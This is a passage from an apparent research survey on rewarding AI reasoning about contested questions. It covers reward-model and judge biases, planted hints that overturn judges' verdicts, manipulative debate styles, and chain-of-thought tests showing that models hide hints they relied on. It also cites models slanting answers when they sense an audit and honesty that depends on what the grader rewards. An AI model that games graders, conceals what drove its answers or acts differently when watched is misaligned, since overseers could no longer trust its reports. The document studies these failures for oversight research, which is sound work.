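None of these projects tested whether a model trained to forecast reasons better about contested questions. Chandak and colleagues came closest. After the forecasting training, their model's stated confidence matched its accuracy better on three sets of factual and scientific questions. The improvement carried over to new subjects, but all of those questions have known answers.

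They also used questions about events up to 2028. Nobody could score these yet, so they checked whether the model's probabilities were consistent with one another, though consistent probabilities can still be wrong. The paper's main text reports that inconsistency fell by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but the results in its appendix give only 15% and 4%. The model improved most on questions that joined two events with "and". The simplest check was whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and there inconsistency rose by 46% and 37% on the two measures. This check matters especially for contested questions, because a model that argues for whatever answer a question seems to suggest may rate both a claim and its denial as likely.

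Another of their experiments suggests that the habits can be specific to one question format. Training only on yes-or-no questions hardly improved the model's answers to open questions, and training only on open questions did not improve its yes-or-no forecasts. Habits that do not reliably carry over from one format of forecast to another may not carry over to ethics either.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the reward.

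| Training | Score on open-ended conversation |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, rewarded for correct answers | 29.9% |
| Questions from many subjects, rewarded for correct answers | 35.1% |
| Conversations, scored by a reward model | 61.2% |

Some of the benefit of training on checkable questions carried over to conversation. But another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3%, so more of them may not close the gap. The score is how often a language model chose the trained model's response over a standard one, so it does not measure whether the trained model weighed considerations fairly.

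Skills can also fail to transfer between two checkable fields. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that models that reason well about science are not reliably good at predicting scientific advances.

### Choosing a method by its record

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a more ambitious use of checkable questions, which the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organization Forethought. The plan has three steps:

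1. Developers train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or approaches to forming beliefs. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to simple general principles.
2. They compare the systems on checkable questions in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They ask the most successful systems the questions that nobody can check, and trust the answers. They might also combine the views of several systems.

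The first step assumes that developers can vary how a system forms beliefs and attribute differences in performance to those changes. How these approaches rank may also depend on the measure of performance. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared models trained with five scoring rules. The models trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores each did best on the score used to train them.

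The second step can distinguish between systems only if they answer checkable questions differently. Suppose two systems have identical records in science and forecasting, but one relies on the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, while the other rejects it as a bias. Their records give no reason to prefer either system.

Even if one system clearly wins, the third step works only if good methods are the same in both domains. The philosopher Timothy Williamson's views support this premise. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a 2026 post, he thinks that philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers. If so, an AI that can do science should be able to do philosophy.

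The post's author thinks the opposing view of Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, is more likely to be correct. Dai argues that people understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does, and that the two fields' methods look different on the surface. Dai would therefore find it suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both.

Bentham's Bulldog raises the further objection that a good method may not be enough without the right starting intuitions, because careful reasoning can make a person's moral beliefs consistent but still wrong. Bentham's Bulldog replies that training a superintelligence might also give it accurate intuitions, since it should lack common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because it is hard to visualize.

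That reply works best where people agree on what counts as a bias. Someone who would pay no more to save 200,000 lives than to save 2,000 has probably neglected scale. But philosophers disagree about whether a tiny chance of saving 200,000 people is worth more than saving one for certain, and we can't tell from a forecasting record which intuition is mistaken.

Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the plan might fail but says it comes about as close to the right answers as anyone can get. A commenter objected that if the two domains differ in relevant ways, people should use careful reasoning to adjust for the differences instead of only extrapolating from a track record. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that developers should probably also test the systems on unverifiable questions where people are confident of the answer.

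The commenter thought this was better but still incomplete, because people can also ask whether the norms a system follows are plausible in themselves. Calling certain answers right also leaves open which philosophical method to use to identify them. A developer who also tested whether the norms were plausible would again need an answer key, though perhaps only for questions that few people dispute.

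The post reports no trial of Shulman's plan, which requires systems more capable than today's. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions, but this is a personal judgment about whether such AI is possible, not a measured success rate for the plan.

### A ladder of graders

The same post also proposes an approach that does grade work on unverifiable questions. Human philosophers first grade models on how skillfully they reason, not on whether the philosophers share their conclusions. A conclusion counts against a model only if, like the claim that the Earth is flat, it is wrong enough to reveal bad reasoning. Training on these grades should produce models somewhat better than most philosophers. Those models then grade the next generation, which grades the one after it.

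This ladder depends on graders being able to recognize work better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog argues that seeing that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did very good philosophy is easier than doing philosophy at that level. Another commenter found this far from obvious. Readers today also know Parfit's reputation, but a grader would have to judge new arguments without that help.

Experiments with checkable questions give some reason to doubt models' reliability as graders. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that judging an answer without a reference solution can be almost as hard for models as producing one. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models judge other models' answers more accurately on questions they can answer correctly themselves.

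Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested something close to one rung of the ladder. They trained three models to judge mathematics answers from weaker models, and all three were less accurate on answers from stronger models. Retraining the judges on the stronger models' answers helped. But the researchers used known correct solutions to tell the judges which answers were right, and a philosopher on the ladder would have no such solutions.

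Small risks also add up over many generations. If each generation independently has a 90% chance of passing on good standards, the chance that five in a row succeed is 59%. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studied chains in which each model oversees a stronger one. It estimated success rates from 9% to 52% across four games at a fixed gap in ability, and lower rates for stronger systems.

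In Cooper and colleagues' ratings of philosophical critiques, stronger models generally agreed more closely with the experts' rankings, which provides some support for the ladder. But agreement with experts cannot show that a model would recognize an argument that was better than any the experts could produce.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of graders and trusting the conclusions they converge on. Agreement would be good evidence if the lines were independent, but models often learn from much the same texts, and all the lines might start from the same philosophers' grades. The lines might also never converge. The post acknowledges that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could be equally good philosophers, in which case grading skill would never settle their dispute.

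### Ability and disposition

Some people expect AI to become able to do philosophy without a special training plan. Bentham's Bulldog points out that evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they developed this ability. General intelligence might bring it to AI too, though Bentham's Bulldog considers this uncertain.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, also expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability by default. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He considers disposition the harder part. A system may know how people would reason about a question on reflection and still not reason that way itself.

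The essay treats philosophy partly as a way of extending familiar concepts, such as manipulation, to unfamiliar cases. An advanced AI might foresee that a person will give opposite answers to a question depending on how the AI words it. It cannot simply ask her which wording is fair, because how it asks may determine her reply. The AI needs to understand manipulation well and be disposed to apply that understanding.

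The same distinction matters for forecasting rewards. A model could learn to weigh evidence evenly when it expects its answer to be scored and still slant its argument about rent control. If the habit depends on what the grader rewards, as honesty did for the late snapshot of o3, it may not carry over to questions that nobody grades.

Carlsmith also suspects that some philosophical methods are particular to humans, especially in ethics. Different intelligent species might converge on similar ways of predicting whether a new technology is safe, because events show which predictions were right. Developers can also test methods for long-run forecasting by grading short-run forecasts. Ethics has no such feedback, and there may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practices to a new case, such as using pigs in medical experiments.

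Teaching AI to do ethics as people would want might therefore be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it science. If so, Shulman's plan could select excellent forecasters whose moral reasoning few people would endorse. People also differ in how they extend their moral concepts, so a developer would still have to decide whose way to teach.

Carlsmith's remedies include collecting examples of excellent human philosophy, training related skills such as calibration, and studying how models behave when they reflect on their own views. These are research proposals, and the essay reports no experiments.

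### Plausibility as a target and as a test

Wei Dai doubts that philosophical ability will arrive in time. Dai's 2024 post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compared philosophy with the trouble image generators then had with hands. Good training examples were scarce for both. But anyone can spot a hand with six fingers, and developers can always photograph more hands. Philosophy has no such quick feedback, and nobody has a good explicit account of what makes philosophical reasoning work. Image generators have since become much better at hands, as Dai's comparison would predict for a task that is easy to check, but this improvement doesn't test the claim about philosophy.

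A commenter asked why models would not learn philosophy from existing literature and human feedback, and suggested that people would refuse to give power to models they could see were incompetent. Dai replied that this was too uncertain to rely on, and that AI optimized for persuasion might lead people to accept bad arguments.

Dai worries that human feedback rewards plausibility. In another online discussion, Dai argued that people who start out confused about philosophy can come to find incompatible views highly plausible, depending on the path they take, and cited the differences between analytic, continental and non-Western philosophy as evidence. A model trained to sound plausible could therefore lead people to any of several conclusions without getting closer to the truth. Dai would prefer to make the model competent in some other way and use plausibility only to detect errors.

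The other participant in the discussion replied that every method optimizes for how good an answer seems to someone, and that even consistency checks are a kind of plausibility check. This argument applies less to resolved forecasts, because an election result doesn't depend on how convincing anyone found the prediction. But someone still has to judge whether the model's good habits carry over to contested questions, and the argument applies more strongly to that judgment.

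A developer can still reward only resolved forecasts and use expert ratings of contested arguments as a separate test. Since the ratings never enter the reward, training cannot directly teach the model to please the raters, and an improvement in its ratings would be some evidence that what it learned from forecasting transfers to contested questions. But if the developer runs the training many times and keeps whichever model the raters like best, the developer is again selecting for plausibility.

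## Checking the grader for opinions of its own

Outside forecasts and surveys, most of the rewards described so far depend on a person or a model that reads an argument and scores it. A developer can tell this grader to ignore the conclusion, but the conclusion may still affect the score. If the grader scores arguments for a rent cap slightly higher than equally good arguments against one, the reward favors support for the cap, although nobody chose that.

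### How a small preference becomes the answer key

Suppose a model makes 16 equally good attempts at the rent question, eight for the cap and eight against. The grader gives 0.70 to each argument for the cap and 0.68 to each argument against it. DeepSeek's group comparison turns that 0.02 gap into an advantage of +1 for each argument in favor of the cap and −1 for each argument against it. An outcome reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no would produce the same advantages.

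Real attempts differ in quality, which dilutes the effect. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the grader's preference contributes only about ±0.1 to each advantage. But over thousands of training steps, differences in quality average out between the two sides, leaving a consistent push toward the side the grader prefers.

One way a grader's preferences can enter a score is through "fallacy oversight", which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) includes among the known biases of model judges. A judge with this bias overlooks errors in the reasoning and attends only to whether the final result is correct, which on a contested question can only mean whether it matches what the judge already favors.

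### Whose opinions reward models favor

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured the opinions of seven open reward models. Yang gave each model 493 questions from US opinion surveys, paired with every possible answer, and recorded the reward $r$ for each pair. The rewards for a question then became shares of opinion:

$$P(\text{answer } c) = \frac{e^{r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(c')}}$$

If a question has two answers and one earns a reward 1 point higher than the other, that answer gets a 73% share. Yang compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

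The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Agreement was especially high on the order of income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and almost absent for citizenship (0.05). The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Yang also used prompts to try to steer the models toward particular groups, but this did not overcome their biases.

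All seven models date from 2023, and Yang scored answers without supporting arguments. The results show that reward models can have opinions, but not how much those opinions affect the scores they give to arguments.

Some of these preferences come from the language model that the reward model is built on. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models built on Meta's Llama favor words related to agency (roughly, achievement and independence), while those built on Google's Gemma favor words related to communion (roughly, care and connection). The researchers found the same difference in the underlying Llama and Gemma models. Two graders built on the same model may therefore share a bias even if different people trained them.

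### When judges disagree about logic

A grader's preference for one side could also affect how it judges the reasoning. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides relevant evidence from 21 language models, which compared 50,013 pairs of responses. Each model picked the better response overall and, in separate calls, the response with more of each of 87 attributes, such as detail or logical validity. The researchers asked about each attribute twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and kept only the answers that stayed the same.

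The table shows how often two judges agreed about an attribute, depending on whether they had picked the same winner. Random answers would agree half the time.

| Attribute | Same winner | Different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Level of detail | 94.4% | 92.5% |
| Logical validity | 89.6% | 67.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |
| Internal consistency | 79.1% | 59.6% |

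Judges who preferred different responses still agreed about which was longer, but agreed much less about which was more logical. A judge may find the logic better in the response it already prefers. Or the judges may have disagreed about the logic first and picked different winners as a result, which would be reasonable. The study can't separate these explanations. When judges picked different winners, both gave a stable answer about logical validity only 14% of the time. The pairs also came from general tasks such as chat and summarization, not from contested questions.

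Cao and colleagues also calculated how much each attribute counted toward a judge's overall choice. Learning new weights from reference labels raised the judges' average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. A developer could combine attribute ratings using published weights instead of asking the grader for an overall score. This would show how much each attribute counts, but it wouldn't help if the rating for logic already depended on the conclusion.

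More direct evidence comes from experiments that keep an argument fixed and change its named source. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) reports that models rate the same argument differently depending on the source, and that the effect depends on the argument's content. One prominent case is a national-security argument attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK. In the written explanations examined, the models had factored their judgments about the source into their scores for the argument's strength.

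A grader's explanations of its verdicts often leave out its biases. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges favored responses labeled as recent or as written by an expert, but almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations. A developer who reads only the explanations would miss most of this bias.

### Explanations and hints that change a verdict

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested whether an explanation makes judges more likely to accept an answer, even a wrong one. They gave 14 models 180 questions about images, each with a proposed answer, of which 96 were wrong and 84 were right. The models judged each answer alone, then with various explanations supporting it.

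| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| A chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, but did not clearly change their average ability to tell the two apart. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the judges also accepted more right answers, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Generic text that did not support the particular answer did not make the judges more accepting. Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected wrong answers more often when those answers came with explanations.

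These judges could have checked each answer against an image. A grader reading an argument about free will has nothing comparable to check it against, though Cai and colleagues did not test such questions. Their result resembles Howe and Carroll's finding that slanted reasoning led a small monitor to approve answers it would otherwise have flagged.

A hint about the expected verdict can have a similar effect, even on a judge that investigates for itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models tools for checking whether another AI system had completed a task, for instance by querying a database. They then added a false note that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. The note overturned up to 40% of initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset.

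In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges investigated, stated the right conclusion in their own words and then deferred to the note. Verdicts stated as fact in a note had much more effect than requests to check something, and confident wording increased the effect. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals but also made the judges ignore notes that would have corrected their mistakes.

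A developer might plant such hints by accident. If a rubric for rent control begins by saying that most economists oppose it, the grader can infer which verdict is expected. Examples in the prompt can also hint at a verdict. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested judges of answers to questions about videos. When most of the sample verdicts in their prompt were "yes", the share of answers they accepted rose by about 27 percentage points on one dataset and 16 on another. Sample verdicts that were mostly "no" did not produce a matching drop. If every example argument in a grader's prompt favors the same side, the grader might learn to favor that side too.

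### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Developers often test a reward model by checking how often it prefers the same response as people do. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes also measuring *rationale consistency*, which is whether the reward model gives the same reasons as people did.

Rationale consistency is the average share of experts' points that a reward model recovers in its own reasons. To measure it, the researchers took expert comparisons of two responses and used GPT-5 to split each expert's explanation into separate points. The reward model lists its reasons before choosing a response, and another model matches them to the expert's points. Each reason can match only one point, so a single vague remark can't count for several.

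In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The expert preferred response B, partly because response A broke the limit and never named the game. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. O3 counted the characters, noticed the missing name and made three of the expert's four points. O3-mini made none of them and instead praised B's emojis and the fact that B labeled its ads as under 100 characters. Across the full test, the two models chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on that measure.

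Wang and colleagues then trained reward models with and without credit for their reasons. The standard version earned 1 for choosing the response that people preferred and 0 otherwise. The other version multiplied that score by

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k \text{ matched}} P_k$$

where $H$ is the number of points the expert made and $P_k$ is the share of the model's first $k$ reasons that match one of them. The sum includes only the positions $k$ where the reason matches. If the expert made four points and the model's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 4 = 0.42. If its third and fifth match instead, the score is (1/3 + 2/5) ÷ 4 = 0.18. The model therefore earns more for giving the important reasons first.

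| | Before training | Rewarded for the choice only | Rewarded for choice and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it to the other | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

Rewarding only the choice produced a grader that seemed to pick a winner and then praise it, an effect outcome rewards can have on any model. Rewarding the reasons as well as the choice improved the choices. The larger of the two models trained this way averaged 84.6% on two tests of reward models, compared with 80.3% for its standard counterpart. When Wang and colleagues used each version to train a chatbot, the one trained with the reasons-rewarded version wrote better. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the reward model began making choices that contradicted its own reasons.

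This method would need changes for contested questions. The score is multiplied by whether the grader made the "right" choice, meaning the one the annotator preferred, so a grader that prefers the other side scores zero even if its reasons are excellent. In building the creative-writing test, the researchers also discarded examples on which annotators disagreed, leaving 207 of 350. That filter would be especially likely to remove contested questions.

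A developer could instead collect reasons from people on both sides and measure how many of each side's reasons the grader recovers. A grader that recovers three of four points made by supporters of rent control but only one of four made by opponents may be overlooking much of the opponents' case, even if its verdict matches the majority's.

### An audit before training

Accuracy on ordinary test questions would not reveal most of these problems, so a developer needs tests designed to find them. An audit could have four parts:

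1. **Attach the same argument to opposite conclusions.** Write that nine of twelve similar towns saw rents fall after introducing a cap, so an invented town should adopt one. Then change "fall" to "rise" and reverse the recommendation. Both versions should get the same score. As a further check, reverse only the recommendation, so that it no longer follows. The score should drop equally in both directions.
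2. **Compare equally good arguments for each side.** Commission sound arguments from people who hold each position, then make a flawed copy of each, for instance by removing its decisive reason.
3. **Score everything again with a judge from another developer**, preferably built on a different base model.
4. **Compare the scores with those of human raters who hold different views on the question.**

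The town needs to be invented because a grader may have evidence about a real one. Marking down a false claim about a real town would be good grading, not bias.

The second part shows whether a grader is responding to quality or to the conclusion. Suppose two graders give these average scores:

| | Sound, for the cap | Flawed, for the cap | Sound, against the cap | Flawed, against the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
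| Grader A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Grader B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Grader A subtracts 0.20 for a flaw in an argument on either side, so its scores reflect quality. But it also adds 0.20 for supporting the cap, so a flawed argument for the cap scores the same as a sound argument against it.

Grader B scores sound arguments on both sides almost equally, with a gap of only 0.02. But it subtracts 0.10 for a flaw in an argument for the cap and 0.38 for a flaw in an argument against it. This is the same double standard the shopkeepers' adviser applied. An audit that used only sound arguments would miss it. A model trained by grader B would get more reward by arguing for the cap whenever its arguments were likely to contain flaws.

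Detecting a small preference takes many examples. If the score gap between matched arguments varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 400 pairs has a standard error of 0.01, which is barely small enough to detect the 0.02 preference in the earlier calculation.

A developer could partly correct grader A by comparing arguments only with others that reach the same conclusion. The bonus for supporting the cap would then cancel out. But the model would have no incentive to move to a better-supported conclusion, and the correction wouldn't remove grader B's double standard.

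*Choosing other judges.* *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, shows how to do the third part. Its main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and the study tested no other Anthropic model, so the judge never scored responses from its own model family. The researchers rescored everything with GLM-4.7 and also hid the countries' names. Neither change altered the main conclusions.

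Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are neutral, though. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges chosen for their different political leanings. They agreed closely, but they gave a text written to be balanced an average score of 15.5 on the left-leaning side of the scale, so either the text leaned left or all three judges did. For comparison, a clearly left-wing text scored 50.1 and a clearly right-wing one −62.3.

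Adding judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote when judges' errors are correlated. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 90% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.5, the formula gives only 82%. Judges that learned the same political leaning from similar training data would have correlated errors.

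*Choosing human raters.* Researchers often check model judges against whoever is available. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared a panel of model judges with three volunteers from the researchers' laboratory and found that their ratings of political slant had a correlation of 0.63. The researchers did not choose the volunteers for their differing views, so the comparison can't show whether people on the left and right would find the panel equally fair.

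To audit the grader, a developer could recruit supporters and opponents of rent control and have both groups rank the arguments for it and, separately, the arguments against it. Raters have less chance to reward their own conclusion when they compare two arguments for the same side. If both groups rank one argument above another and the grader's ranking differs, the grader is probably wrong. The developer would not have to decide which group was right about rent control.

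The audit should give the grader the same prompt as training does. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on standard political tests but shifted when the questioner seemed conservative. If the prompt contains signs of a political bias audit, a grader might likewise give more balanced scores than it would in training.

### Debate as a grading method

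Another way to limit a grader's mistakes is to have an opponent point them out. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when an opponent is trying to expose them.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two models read a story and argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. The judge had not read the story and saw only the three-round debate. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

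| Help for the judge | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters led judges to the right answer more often, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent. Judges with a single adviser were right less often when the adviser was more persuasive. A grader that reads one argument at a time is like a judge with a single adviser, so training a model to score well with that grader could make the grader's verdicts less reliable.

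These results depend on the genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right. They also chose questions that readers with unlimited time had all answered correctly and considered unambiguous, so the questions were not contested.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) examined how easily rhetoric can sway human judges. They wrote 68 debates based on four detective stories, in which one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a manipulative style: extra length, unnecessary jargon, logical fallacies, or repeated appeals to information introduced early. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect.

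The manipulation shifted verdicts toward the side using it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulative side, and those who did were less likely to choose that side.

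Speaking order may have mattered more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the speaker who accused the culprit went first and 41% when that speaker went second, so they sided with the first speaker about six times in ten whether that speaker was right or wrong. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, and there were only four stories, so the first speakers may simply have had stronger cases.

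The two studies are compatible because Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, while Liu and colleagues gave an extra advantage to one. They also instructed the models to be manipulative and kept only debates in which the manipulation had swayed at least one model judge. Liu and colleagues did not test whether models would learn these styles from training, though a reward for winning debates would favor them.

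### Debate without a known answer

Both studies could count how often judges were right, but on whether the city should cap rents, a developer can count only how often each side wins. A side might win because it had better reasons, because the judge already shared its values, or because its case was easier to present. If the developer rewards the model for recommending the winning side, the developer is treating the judge's opinion as the correct answer.

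Debate can still settle smaller points. An opponent has a reason to find a misquoted study or an objection that the other side never answered, and a judge can check those without deciding the whole question. The debate may also make clear whether the debaters disagree about how many flats landlords would withdraw or about how to weigh present tenants against future ones. A developer could reward a debater for exposing errors that a separate check confirms.

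A developer could also reward skill while adjusting for the judge's preferred side. Khan and colleagues had debaters swap positions and averaged the results, since some answers are easier to defend. Suppose a judge picks the supporter of the cap in 70% of debates. An opponent who wins 40% of the time beats that side's usual 30% and could earn +0.10, while a supporter who wins 70% would earn nothing extra.

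This reward doesn't favor either conclusion, but it trains advocacy. Each debater receives its conclusion before it starts to reason, so its argument is a rationalization by design. Any deliberation has to come from the judge, whose own opinions still need checking.

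## Testing whether the reasoning produced the conclusion

A model trained with an outcome reward may, like a debater, argue for a verdict that its reasoning did not produce. Many researchers still assume that a model's chain of thought shows how it reached its answer. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that mention chain-of-thought reasoning. It classified about 22% as basing a method or a safety claim on that assumption.

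To check that assumption, a tester has to change something and see whether the answer changes. The tests below start with those that need the least work and access. Most published versions use questions with known answers, so they must be adapted for moral dilemmas.

### Answering without reasoning

The tester asks the model the same questions twice, once letting it reason first and once telling it to give only the answer. If the model does equally well both times, it didn't need the reasoning.

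*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on five small chat models. On logic puzzles, reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%. On judgments about whether someone's behavior is socially acceptable, reasoning made almost no difference (90% without it, 89% with it), and the same was true of the other four models.

A model that is equally accurate without written reasoning may still rely on the reasoning when it does write it. Equal accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers, because reasoning might correct ten answers and spoil ten others, so the tester should compare the answers one by one.

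### Cutting short, deleting and altering the steps

A more direct test is to alter the model's chain of thought and have the model answer again. The tester can cut the text off halfway, delete a sentence, or rewrite it so that it leads to a different conclusion. Tamera Lanham and colleagues used several of these methods on Claude models in 2023 and found that the models relied on their reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

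When Cox and colleagues replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead introduced a mistake that implied the opposite answer, the models often changed their answers to match. On questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, more than half of the answers changed for every model. A model can therefore reach an answer without written reasoning and still change it when the reasoning implies a different one, so deleting the reasoning doesn't test whether it can change the answer.

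The main evidence that some models depend on their reasoning comes from *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026). They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and measured *necessity*, the share of deletions that changed the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini scored between 74% and 88% on five of six tasks and 24% on medical questions. Most general-purpose models scored far lower.

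| Model | Necessity, judging film reviews | Necessity, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 36% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 5% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 9% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their reasoning. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- Some of the figures are lower than guessing would produce. A film review is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed after seeing one sentence of its reasoning would repeat its original answer about half the time. For o4-mini, the figure was 1.6%. It may often have returned no usable answer, which the test would then have counted as a change.
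- OpenAI doesn't show outsiders o4-mini's private chain of thought. The deleted sentences probably came from the explanation in its visible answer.
- DeepSeek-R1-70B is one of the smaller R1 models trained only by imitation. Basu and Chakraborty also classified Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained by reinforcement learning because of how it behaved, so its low score can't support their explanation.
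- They cite a study by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

A low score is also ambiguous, because an argument may contain more than one sufficient reason. If it contains two complete routes to the answer and the tester deletes a step from one, the other still leads to the answer, and necessity is zero. Two routes are therefore enough to explain a score as low as GPT-5.4's 0.1%, although Basu and Chakraborty reply that it would require an implausible 1,000, because a model with $k$ independent routes could still show necessity of up to $1/k$.

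Their most relevant finding for contested questions comes from invented reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. Three models with otherwise low necessity scores reached 28% to 35% on these reviews, compared with 3% to 18% on reviews with a single signal. Contested questions also involve conflicting considerations, so models may depend on their reasoning more there than these averages suggest.

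### Planting a hint

The tester can also add something that may influence the answer and see whether the model reports it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong option. If a model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as influential and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the model acknowledged relying on it in its chain of thought. The share of switches in which the model did so ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

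Young also scored the same responses with a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
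| The question's metadata lists this option as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion probably arises because a model can mention the professor without acknowledging that it relied on that opinion. The wording of the hint also matters. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test but 39% in an earlier one by Yanda Chen and colleagues, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. A rate of "unfaithful reasoning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hint and the scoring method.

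Users may see even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers.

If a model follows a hint without acknowledging it, its chain of thought has left out a cause. The rest of the reasoning may still have contributed, and Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's caution that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. If the model does acknowledge the hint, that shows only that it reported this one influence. Young compared one answer with the hint to one without it, so the mere presence of extra text may have caused some switches. A control prompt with an irrelevant sentence of similar length would help rule that out.

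### Asking the question in two forms

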